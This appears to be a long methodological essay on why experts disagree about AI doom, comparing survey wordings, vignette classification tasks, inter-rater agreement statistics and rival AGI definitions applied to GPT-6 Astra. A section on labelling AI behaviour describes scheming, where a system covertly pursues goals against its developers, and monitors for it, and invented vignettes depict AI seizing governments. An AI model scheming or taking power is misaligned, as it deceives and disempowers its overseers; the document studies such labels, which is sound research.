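The newest wave has a similar spread. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the wave's quartiles for extinction or extreme disempowerment as 1%, 10% and 25%. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, so the median changed as much over a year with the same wording as it did between different wordings in 2023.

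The three questions describe the outcome in the same way, so the experiment didn't vary the part of the definition that experts dispute most. It therefore doesn't show that definitions account for 0.6% of the disagreement about AI catastrophe. To find out how much it matters whether people count disempowerment, the researchers would have had to ask some respondents about extinction alone.

Comparing wordings across surveys also changes who is answering. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which AI experts gave a median of 3% for AI causing human extinction by 2100. The AI Impacts respondents gave 5% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. The difference of two percentage points could come from the broader outcome, the later deadline or the choice of experts.

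All participants in the AI Impacts survey also answered a more general question, in which they had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. One would expect a higher mean than in the other questions, because "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction or disempowerment, and a world with HLMI is presumably more dangerous than one that may never get it. People may well give smaller numbers when they have to divide 100% among five options.

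Grace and colleagues think the similar medians might mean that respondents who imagined extremely bad outcomes were mostly thinking of extinction or disempowerment. But people with quite different outcomes in mind could also arrive at 5%. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so other researchers could at least compare each person's answer to the general question with their answer to one of the three specific ones.

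### Two questions for the same people

The 2021 survey that led to the argument about the word "drastically" used the other design, asking everyone two questions. About 117 people received it, and 44 responded. The median answer was 20% for the risk from too little technical safety research and 30% for the risk from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended. The means were roughly 30% and 40%.

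The two questions name different causes, so that 10-point difference doesn't measure disagreement about definitions. Many respondents explained their two numbers by what they expected to happen. One, who gave 26% and 66%, thought researchers might solve the technical problem but the developers of powerful AI might still apply the solution badly or not at all. Another gave 20% and 90% because they thought technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. The phrase that people later argued about, "drastically less", appears in both questions, so comparing them can't show how people understood it.

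The written comments are more useful here because several respondents volunteered a second number for another reading of the same question. The AI Impacts surveys lack this direct comparison.

| Question | First answer | Other reading | Answer on that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems not doing what deployers intended | 50% | Leave out futures in which AI merely never becomes capable enough to do what people want | About 15% |
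| Same | 56% | Take "intended" literally, even where the deployers' intentions are bad for the future | About 38% |
| Same | 96% | Don't count a disaster as unintended if the deployers didn't care what happened | About 85% |
| Too little safety research | 15% | Imagine researchers building the first AGI slowly and carefully, instead of handing a plan to others | About 30% |

These shifts range from 11 to 35 points, so how these four people read the question clearly affected their answers. They are probably not typical, since people are more likely to leave a comment when the wording gives them trouble. Another respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, found "drastically less" confusing because it could describe either a wonderful future that could have been even better or the destruction of the world. This respondent tried to choose an answer between the two readings.

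The comments also show how much disagreement would remain. Respondents who explained their answers gave probabilities from 2% to 96% for the second question, a range far wider than any of the shifts in the table.

One reader compared the results with roughly 15 earlier estimates of existential risk from AI and ranked the survey's figures about fourth highest. The reader warned that most of these estimates weren't directly comparable, because some covered only extinction, one type of scenario, or the period before 2070. The reader listed different operationalizations first among the possible explanations, but doubted that anything on the list could account for the size and direction of the difference. Another participant suspected that people give lower probabilities in public to avoid seeming strange. If so, two people's published figures can differ even when they share a definition and a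 forecast.

### What follows from an effect of wording

Two wordings of a question can produce different answers even when respondents agree on what the terms mean, so the size of the difference does not measure disagreement about definitions. In an invented example, every respondent sees a 4% chance of extinction and a 12% chance that people survive but permanently lose control to AI. Researchers ask half of them about extinction and the other half about extinction or loss of control. The first group answers 4% and the second 16%. The answers differ by 12 points, although all the respondents hold the same beliefs and understand the terms in the same way.

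Now suppose the researchers ask the same people about an "existential catastrophe" instead, with slightly different phrasing for each group. In both groups, half the members take the term to mean extinction and answer 4%, while the other half include loss of control and answer 16%. Both groups give the same mix of answers, so the phrasing has no effect, even though the whole spread comes from differing definitions. An experiment with wording can therefore miss definitional disagreement entirely, and it can also find a large effect among people who agree on definitions.

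AI Impacts varied a definition in an experiment and found no effect. It asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research and gave examples of what the term covers. Half of the 2023 respondents saw an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models. Their answers were almost the same as those of the other half (p = 0.56). Respondents may have already counted work on bias as safety research, skimmed the examples, or thought work on bias deserved the same priority as the rest. The result therefore doesn't show whether they had the same concept of safety research.

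Changing the wording of a question can also have a large effect that has little to do with what its terms mean. Grace and colleagues report that when Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways, the estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. Estimates were much lower when people had first seen the odds of some other rare events. These examples show people what very small probabilities look like, but they don't change what counts as an existential catastrophe.

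People can also interpret the same wording differently. In a 2012–2013 survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One respondent could not say what a "typical human" is. AI Impacts avoided that phrase, but "severe disempowerment" is at least as open to interpretation. Differences in interpretation may therefore account for some unknown part of the 99.4% of the variance that lies among people who read the same question. The rest comes from different expectations and from noise in numbers that people make up on the spot.

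### Giving every expert every definition

A better survey would first ask each expert for the probability of an "existential catastrophe" without defining the term, then ask for a probability under each definition of interest. The table shows hypothetical answers from three experts.

| | Own understanding of the term | Extinction only | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 16% | 4% | 16% |
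| Expert 2 | 4% | 4% | 16% |
| Expert 3 | 40% | 35% | 40% |

Experts 1 and 2 seem to disagree in the first column, but they give the same answers when they use the same definition. Expert 3 is more worried than both under either definition. Compared with their original answers, the variance among the three falls by about 43% with the broad definition but only 5% with the narrow one, because the narrow definition removes the disagreement between Experts 1 and 2 but leaves Expert 3 further from Expert 1 than before. If researchers had given each expert only one of the two definitions, as AI Impacts does with HLMI and FAOL, they could have estimated the average effect of the wording but not these reductions in variance.

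People who see several definitions in a row may adjust their numbers to look consistent, or exaggerate the differences because they assume the researchers want to see them. AI Impacts asked each participant about either fixed years or fixed probabilities throughout its survey to avoid confusion. Researchers could randomize the order of the definitions and compare respondents' first answers, which they give before seeing the other versions. If later answers show a very different effect of wording, the earlier questions probably influenced them. Researchers could also check for contradictions, such as a respondent rating extinction as more likely than "extinction or loss of control".

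The researchers would also need to keep the HLMI and FAOL questions identical except for their definitions. Both should include the assumption that science continues undisturbed, and the list of occupations should appear before both or before neither. The researchers could then ask respondents whether their FAOL date is the year machines could do all jobs or the year machines actually do them. The answers would show how many people had ignored the instruction about adoption.

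Finally, some experts should answer the same question twice, a few weeks apart. Many respondents to the 2021 survey said their probabilities were unstable or might change with more thought. If an expert's answer to the same wording changes by 10 percentage points in a month, a 10-point difference between their answers under two definitions doesn't show that the definitions caused it.

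## Asking experts which hypothetical outcomes count

A classification task can reveal which definition experts use when they aren't given one. Researchers describe an imagined outcome in a short text, or vignette, tell experts to suppose that it has happened, and ask whether it counts as, for example, an existential catastrophe. Experts don't estimate probabilities, so someone who thinks the outcome is very unlikely can give the same answer as someone who expects it within ten years.

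### How to build the vignettes

Researchers first list the features on which definitions might differ. For "existential catastrophe", these include how many people die, whether humanity can recover, who holds power afterwards and what part AI played. They then write a base vignette and change one feature at a time, so they can trace a change in an expert's answer to that feature. The experts and answers in the table are invented.

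| Vignette | Feature changed | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI systems seize command of every government and army. Nobody dies and people live comfortably, but they can never remove the systems from power. | None (base) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B. As in A, but half of humanity dies in the takeover. | Deaths | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| C. As in A, but people remove the systems after 30 years and govern themselves again. | Reversibility | No | No | No | No |
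| D. As in A, but the systems immediately hand power to a few families, whom nobody can ever remove. | Who holds power | No | No | Yes | No |
| E. As in A, but the systems don't seize power. Voters in every country give it to them. | AI's role | Yes | No | No | No |
| F. As in A, but everyone dies. | Deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Expert 1 says yes to A, but no if people regain power or if the new rulers are human, so Expert 1 seems to mean any permanent loss of power to AI. Expert 2 counts only extinction. Expert 3's answers depend on whether people chose the rulers, not on whether the rulers are human. Expert 4's answers depend on the number of deaths.

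The wording leaves out "control" and "catastrophe", because experts might understand those words differently too. The writer of a vignette can also stipulate things that no observer could check, such as that people will never regain power.

Six vignettes are too few for a real study. Experts 2 and 4 reject the base vignette, so making it milder can't change their answers. To learn whether Expert 4 cares about recovery, researchers would have to ask about a version of B in which the survivors later regain power. Combining two death tolls (nobody and half of humanity) with two versions of each of the other three features gives 16 vignettes, and adding an extinction vignette makes 17.

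Experts should label the vignettes independently and in random order, with a "can't tell" option and space to explain their answers. If they discussed them first, they might settle on a common definition and hide the differences the researchers want to find.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of vignettes to which two people give the same label. But some labels would match even if both people chose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

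κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. In this table, two hypothetical experts label two sets of 20 vignettes.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 8 | 16 |
| Only the first expert says yes | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second expert says yes | 2 | 2 |
| Both say no | 8 | 0 |
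| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In set 1, each expert says yes to half of the vignettes. If they assigned these labels at random, both would say yes to a quarter of the vignettes and no to another quarter, so chance agreement is 50%. In set 2, each says yes to 90%, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The experts still agree on 80% of the vignettes, but this is less than chance agreement, so kappa falls below zero.

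Whether that makes kappa misleading depends on what researchers want to know. In set 2, each expert rejects two vignettes, and they have no rejections in common. Kappa correctly reflects their disagreement about the exceptions. But the 80% agreement rate is more useful for estimating how often the two would use the term the same way.

This problem often arises in practice. In *SpecEval* (2025), for example, three people judged whether AI models' answers complied with a set of rules for the models' behavior. Kappa values were low, which the researchers attributed to most answers being compliant.

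Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters by averaging agreement over all pairs of raters and calculating chance agreement from everyone's labels together. In the illustration with vignettes A to F, 64% of the pairs of labels match, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.27. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) reports both Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa for three AI models that labeled the actions of AI agents. Cohen's kappa was 0.851, 0.738 and 0.685 for the three pairs of models. Fleiss' kappa was 0.759, which is close to the average of those values but doesn't show that one pair agreed less than the others.

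Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing labels, so not every expert has to see every vignette. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others, which is useful if experts choose from an ordered scale such as "setback", "disaster" and "existential catastrophe". It has the same problem as kappa when labels are lopsided, and is −0.08 in set 2.

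Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. With two labels, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes answers. It peaks at 50% when the labels are evenly split and shrinks as they become more lopsided. The idea is that people who give nearly every case the same label probably aren't guessing much. In set 1, AC1 is 0.60, the same as kappa. In set 2, the chance estimate is 18% and AC1 is 0.76.

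The choice of statistic can reverse which of two tasks appears to have higher agreement. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion among AI systems, had two people rate each of 53 transcripts. They agreed on 68% of their yes-or-no answers about the conversations, with a kappa of 0.27. When they judged whether an automatic scorer had classified passages correctly, agreement rose to 76% but kappa fell to 0.14, presumably because they usually accepted the scorer's classification. If the two raters said yes at the same rate as each other, AC1 would be about 0.43 for the first task and 0.67 for the second.

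These figures also depend on which vignettes the researchers choose. Adding ten versions of human extinction would raise the percentage agreement without making the experts' definitions any more similar. Each vignette also counts equally, however likely the experts consider it, so agreement can be high even when they disagree about the one outcome that makes up most of their probability of catastrophe.

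### Separating mistakes from differences in meaning

Experts who share a definition may still label a vignette differently, because one of them answers carelessly or because the text omits a detail that they fill in differently. In vignette A, for example, one expert might picture people who barely notice their new rulers, while another pictures people who are comfortable but confined.

Asking the same experts to label the vignettes again helps detect carelessness. Suppose two experts share a definition, and each mislabels a random 10% of the vignettes each time. Each expert will match their own earlier labels 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the two will match each other equally often. If each matches their own earlier labels 82% of the time but they agree with each other on only 60% of the vignettes, random slips can't explain the difference.

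Showing experts the same vignette twice is less useful for finding unclear vignettes, because they may fill in the missing detail the same way both times. Researchers can instead ask experts to describe the outcome in their own words, or add the detail to the text. Suppose experts disagree about vignette A, but nearly all agree about each of two more detailed versions, one in which the people are contented and one in which they are prisoners. The original wording was then the problem. If experts still disagree about the detailed versions, they probably do mean different things by the term, or value the outcome differently.

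The pattern of answers can also help distinguish careless raters from unclear vignettes. Careless raters often contradict their own earlier labels and may even deny that extinction is an existential catastrophe. An unclear vignette tends to divide raters who agree on most of the others.

A person's standard can also change during the task. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), after a pause, a coder labeling conversations changed the threshold for what counted as "thinking aloud." The coder then relabeled the first 65 turns in a new order, without seeing the old labels. Kappa between the two rounds was only 0.40 for thinking aloud, but 0.84 to 0.96 for every other label. Carelessness would probably have affected the other labels too, so the coder's idea of this one term seems to have changed. If experts' understanding of "loss of control" is equally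 unstable, a single round of labels would make their different definitions look more fixed than they are.

### How many versions of a concept people have

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) used repeated answers to study how much people's ideas of ordinary things differ. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half about animals and half about American politicians. Each participant received one target, such as "finch", and 36 pairs of other animals or politicians. For each pair, such as a whale and a penguin, they chose which was more similar to the target. Every pair appeared twice, and participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

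People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, while the researchers put average agreement between people at 50%. The 50% is hard to interpret, and comparing it directly with the 88% may be misleading. When a question has only two answers, random pairs from a large group agree at least about half the time, even if the group is evenly divided. But the researchers' figures for individual concepts go as low as 33%, so they can't be simple percentages of matching answers.

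The study's main result comes from grouping people who gave similar answers. Its statistical model adds a group only if that explains the answers much better. The model also accounts for how often people contradicted themselves in the experiment, so slips alone shouldn't produce extra groups. With about 100 people per concept, the study found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two random people had the same version was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

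Marti and colleagues also applied a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a sample has missed. They estimated that the wider population might hold up to about 50 versions of some concepts. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. From their answers, the model estimated 6 to 11 versions of the animal concepts and 6 to 16 of the politician concepts.

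We can't infer from these numbers how many definitions of "existential catastrophe" exist. People who disagree about whether a finch is more like a penguin or a whale may still agree about which animals are finches, which is all a classification task measures. Some of the groups may also reflect what people know or think about an animal instead of what they mean by its name.

On most questions, participants expected about two thirds of people to agree with them, whatever the true share was, even when hardly anyone did. AI researchers could be making the same mistake. An expert who wrongly assumes that everyone counts permanent disempowerment will misread other people's probabilities without noticing. A classification task can easily test for this mistake by asking each expert to predict how colleagues will label a vignette.

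Specialists can agree less than the public about a term from their own field. In *Everyone knows what science is…until you ask*, Dubova and Liu (2026) asked 92 scientists and 99 members of the American public how far they agreed with 18 descriptions of science, such as a mirror of reality or a game. The average correlation between two people's answers was 0.23 among scientists and 0.37 among the public. Scientists were split over whether science constructs reality instead of discovering it, with 42% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. The scientists' field, age and gender didn't help to predict their answers.

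About nine in ten of the scientists were visitors to the Santa Fe Institute, an interdisciplinary research center, and Dubova and Liu note that these visitors may differ from the average scientist. The descriptions were metaphors, so people with the same idea of science may have interpreted "a game" differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that AI experts share definitions just because they use the terms every day.

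### Anchoring vignettes

Political scientists have used vignettes to correct people's answers as well as compare them. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people how much say they have in getting their government to address issues that interest them, with five possible answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". But two people with equal influence might disagree about what counts as "a lot of say".

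The researchers therefore asked respondents to use the same scale to rate five hypothetical people who all lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to address the problem and looks set to win. At the other end, Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. Since Moses has the same influence whoever rates him, differences in his ratings show that people use the scale differently.

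To correct someone's answer, the researchers replace it with its position among that person's own ratings of the vignettes. An answer below their rating of Moses becomes 1, an answer equal to it becomes 2, an answer between their ratings of Moses and the next person becomes 3, and so on up to 11. For example, one respondent might report having "some say" but rate Moses as having "a lot". Another might report having only "little say" but rate Moses as having "no say at all" and the next person as having "some say". The first respondent's own answer was higher, but it is corrected to 1, while the second's is corrected to 3.

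King and colleagues tried this in 2002 on 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China. The correction reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of Moses. The study had no independent measure of influence to check this against, but the corrected order fits what is known about the two countries much better than the raw one.

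The method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. It also assumes that they perceive each vignette alike, apart from random error. To make this more likely, the researchers recommend concrete language and changing the names to suit the respondent's culture and sex. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* presents later methods for evaluating and choosing anchoring vignettes.

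Anchoring vignettes could help with vague ratings of AI risk. If a survey asked how much control developers have over their systems, experts could also rate several imaginary developers, such as one who can switch a system off but can't predict what it will do. Researchers could use these extra ratings to correct for differences in how experts use the scale. This correction would be less suitable for "existential catastrophe". Experts may rate the severity of vignette A differently because they disagree about how bad it is for people to live comfortably under AI rule. King and colleagues' method would attribute the different ratings to how experts use the scale, although they may reflect a real disagreement about values.

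### Labels for scheming and other AI behavior

Researchers have measured agreement about some AI behaviors, including scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic monitor for scheming against human judgments. Its F1 score was 90.73%, so it missed few cases and raised few false alarms, but this doesn't show how often people agree with one another. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), two expert reviewers scored 52 online posts for scheming. Their agreement was 0.70 on weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences in scores more than small ones.

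The kappa of 0.70 doesn't show that experts in general share a definition of scheming, because both reviewers worked from the same written scoring guide. The researchers also picked the 52 posts to include examples of each type of behavior and posts without any, and a different selection could have given a different kappa.

In medicine, many clinical trials have a committee of doctors decide whether each reported event, such as a suspected heart attack, meets the trial's written definition. If the doctors agree, they are applying that definition consistently, but they might still have defined a heart attack differently if left to themselves.

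The raters of AI behavior also had an easier job in one respect, because they could look at what a system had written or done. They didn't have to decide whether an imagined future counted as a takeover, a permanent loss of control or an existential catastrophe. We therefore can't use their agreement to estimate how much of the spread in p(doom) comes from experts meaning different things by these terms.

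### Forecasts for described scenarios

The 2021 survey of AI risk scenarios discussed in the first section came closer to covering such outcomes. Of the 135 researchers who received it, 75 replied. They had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and divide 100% among five described scenarios and an "other" option. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI systems taking control of the future.

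The median probabilities of the five scenarios were close together, between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" had a median of 20%. Individual answers varied much more. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. The average distance of answers from the center was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, that distance would have been about 28 points. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

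Some of this spread could come from different definitions of existential catastrophe, even though everyone was forecasting events that the survey described. Suppose two researchers both see a 5% chance that AI systems kill everyone and a 5% chance that people survive but permanently lose their influence. If one counts both outcomes as existential catastrophes, that researcher assigns each scenario 50% of the existential risk. If the other counts only extinction, the shares are 100% and 0%. The survey's definition should have reduced such differences because it explicitly included survival with a permanent and drastic shortfall, but respondents still had to decide what counted as drastic.

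Respondents also had to decide what counted as "due to AI". The phrase was meant to include a nuclear war that a well-behaved AGI would have prevented. One reader objected that this combined the dangers of too much AI with those of too little, which call for opposite remedies. One of the survey's authors defended combining them because in both cases humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by making different decisions about AI. He added that the limits of physics didn't count, since no decision could change them.

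He guessed that most respondents hadn't thought of the cases with too little AI, and that the results were probably not distorted much, though he found it hard to tell. A classification task could have checked this by describing the nuclear war and a few similar cases to the same 75 people and asking which ones they had included. The survey could also have asked whether each of the five scenarios was bad enough to count, since respondents may not have regarded all of them as existential catastrophes.

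### Forecasts for levels of severity

A newer study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland replaced the single threshold with a scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks in their own areas of expertise, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm within five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organizations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

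Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilization. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such harm if no extra efforts were made. The highest average estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

Asking about all five levels lets readers choose their own cutoff. A reader who also counts severe harm as a catastrophe can add the two probabilities. But each level covers many kinds of harm, so readers can't tell a 5% chance of mass death from a 5% chance of a financial crisis based on the answers. The thresholds for deaths and money would be equivalent only if one death were as bad as a loss of $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with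 100 million deaths instead of one million. They also think experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

The definition of a catastrophe also affects comparisons with other studies. In earlier forecasting tournaments, the threshold was about 800 million deaths, and the probabilities for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues attribute these lower figures to the stricter threshold. The threshold must explain some of the difference, but the participants also differed, and domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Nobody asked the same people about both thresholds, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from the definition.

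The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues see this partly as a way to reduce disagreement caused by misunderstood definitions. The method can't measure how much of the disagreement came from such misunderstandings, because experts may also change their answers after reading a good argument or to avoid standing out.

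For one risk, the welfare of AI systems, the explanations did show that experts had read the question differently. The researchers' scale covered only harm to people, property, institutions and the environment, so they told experts to adapt its descriptions of human rights violations. Many found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question more than a judgment about the risk. When asked who was responsible for dealing with the risk, some thought of harm to AI systems and others of harm to humans. The researchers left this risk out of their main figures and warned against taking its low ratings to mean that experts consider it unimportant.

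The risk categories also leave room for interpretation. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's project page, lists one category for AI decisions that diminish human control and another for AI that seeks power in conflict with human goals. An AI takeover could fall under either, so two experts who consider it equally likely might count it under different categories.

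Researchers could find out by asking the experts to assign each of vignettes A to F to a category on the severity scale. Vignette A would be especially informative. It involves no deaths and no obvious financial loss, so an expert who looks mainly at those columns might call it negligible. But the scale also lists "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" among the catastrophic harms, and an expert who focuses on that entry would call the vignette catastrophic.

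## Whether experts apply the terms alike to real systems and incidents

Experts can read a real AI system's test results or try the system themselves, whereas they have to imagine the case in a vignette. If two experts accept the same facts about a system and still label it differently, at least part of the difference must come from how they use the label. But it is hard to establish that they accept the same facts, because nobody can stipulate them for a real system. Two experts who agree on every published result may still disagree about how the system would behave in situations nobody has tested.

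### Five ways to define AGI

Aguilera Briones groups definitions of AGI into five families by what they count as the achievement. Definitions based on task performance require a system to outperform people at many or most cognitive tasks. Economic definitions are based on paid work. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Aguilera Briones also puts HLMI and FAOL in the economic family. In 2023, AI researchers' median forecasts for these two were 69 years apart, so two definitions from the same family can produce very different forecasts.

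Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers, on a scale from "emerging" through "competent" to "superhuman", instead of setting a single threshold. It grades autonomy separately. According to Aguilera Briones, "Competent AGI" is the level that matches most earlier ideas of AGI.

The psychometric approach borrows from human intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each weighted 10%. A system that passes every task scores 100% and counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading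 and writing, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories.

A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues would not call it AGI, but someone who considers that kind of memory inessential might. The score leaves out physical skills and specialized professional knowledge, and the researchers don't offer it as a direct predictor of automation, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean it could do 57% of jobs. Anyone can assess a system by hand and add the best tests available at the time. Because the researchers don't prescribe a fixed set of test questions, two assessors could give the same system different scores.

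François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns tasks it wasn't prepared for. His ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that people find easy. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, similarly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does.

### One claim under all five definitions

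Aguilera Briones used a framework called DAF-AGI, published in June 2026, to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The table gives the result and the reason for each family, based on sources from 2024 and 2025.

| Family | Does the claim hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough | The definition asks only for better performance on those tasks |
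| Economic substitution | Undecided | It would take evidence that AI can replace workers across the economy |
| Levels | No | DeepMind placed the systems at "Emerging AGI", the first level |
| Psychometric profile | No | The systems had severe gaps, especially in long-term memory |
| Skill acquisition | No | The best 2025 competition entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles |

Aguilera Briones traces much of the claim's appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult". The psychometric definition requires a system to match such a person in every area. The claim's proponent uses the same phrase but checks only the tasks they picked. Two people could therefore agree that AGI means matching a well-educated adult, agree on all the test results, and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

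The framework also rates each family as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether the definition can be turned into a test, requires breadth, states how much autonomy is needed, specifies whom to compare the system with, and stays stable over time. Task performance rates partial on the first and low on the other four. The only definition that supports the claim is therefore the one the framework rates least suited to settling public disputes.

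Aguilera Briones chose and sorted the definitions, wrote the claim as a reconstruction of a common argument rather than a quotation from one person, and did the scoring. The paper includes scoring rules so that other people can apply the framework independently, but nobody has yet tested whether different raters agree. The count of one family out of five also doesn't measure how many experts use each definition, so most experts could accept the claim if most had task performance in mind.

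The results may also be out of date, because a newer model has since scored far above 24% on a later version of the ARC-AGI tests. When a system improves, it may meet a definition that it previously failed. This reflects a real change in the system, and it can lead people who use different definitions to agree without changing how they use the word.

### Who called GPT-6 Astra AGI

That model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Business Standard notes that OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly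 defined term".

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced on September 6 that AGI had arrived. Brockman shared the post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Brockman probably did not have a precise threshold in mind, because he left open which of the three models had crossed it.

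Huang didn't define AGI in his post. He had already said in March that AGI existed (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*), defining it at the time as the ability to create a billion-dollar company (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Yet Semafor reported that the leading models of March scored below 1% on the new ARC-AGI-3 test, in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. Huang's verdict in March evidently didn't depend on this skill, which attracted so much attention in September.

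Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies a written definition from August 2025, which describes AGI as software that pursues goals on its own across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester expected AGI to arrive in four stages and now places Astra in the first, "competent AGI", in which a system works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. DeepMind's "Competent AGI" is a much higher standard, which no public system had met according to the sources Aguilera Briones used. Two analysts could therefore use the same phrase and reach opposite verdicts about the same system.

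Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others, objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Business Today reports that Marcus shared a list of ten requirements and judged that Astra met one or two. The list, which he wrote with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, includes writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. Roytburg presents it as a concrete version of the well-educated-adult standard, but few well-educated adults could write such a screenplay. Forrester accuses Marcus of switching from the definition he had helped develop to requirements from a bet, some of which look more like tests for superintelligence. The psychometric scores can't resolve the dispute, because in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

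### Disputes about facts and disputes about the label

Some critics challenged the evidence for Astra's abilities, which people can argue about without using the term AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize measured 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that let Astra keep its internal reasoning between requests. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared the higher score with an older model's 7.8% on the standard software. It also describes how OpenAI changed its published figures after the launch, including Astra's rate of false statements, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. On an independent index that combined several tests, Astra scored 61, the same as its predecessor. Most of the doubts in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* are based on such results.

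ARC Prize's position is also partly about evidence. It accepts both scores and found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. But it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world. Co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. Under ARC Prize's definition, whether Astra is AGI depends on whether it can learn any human skill, a factual question that performance on these games can't settle.

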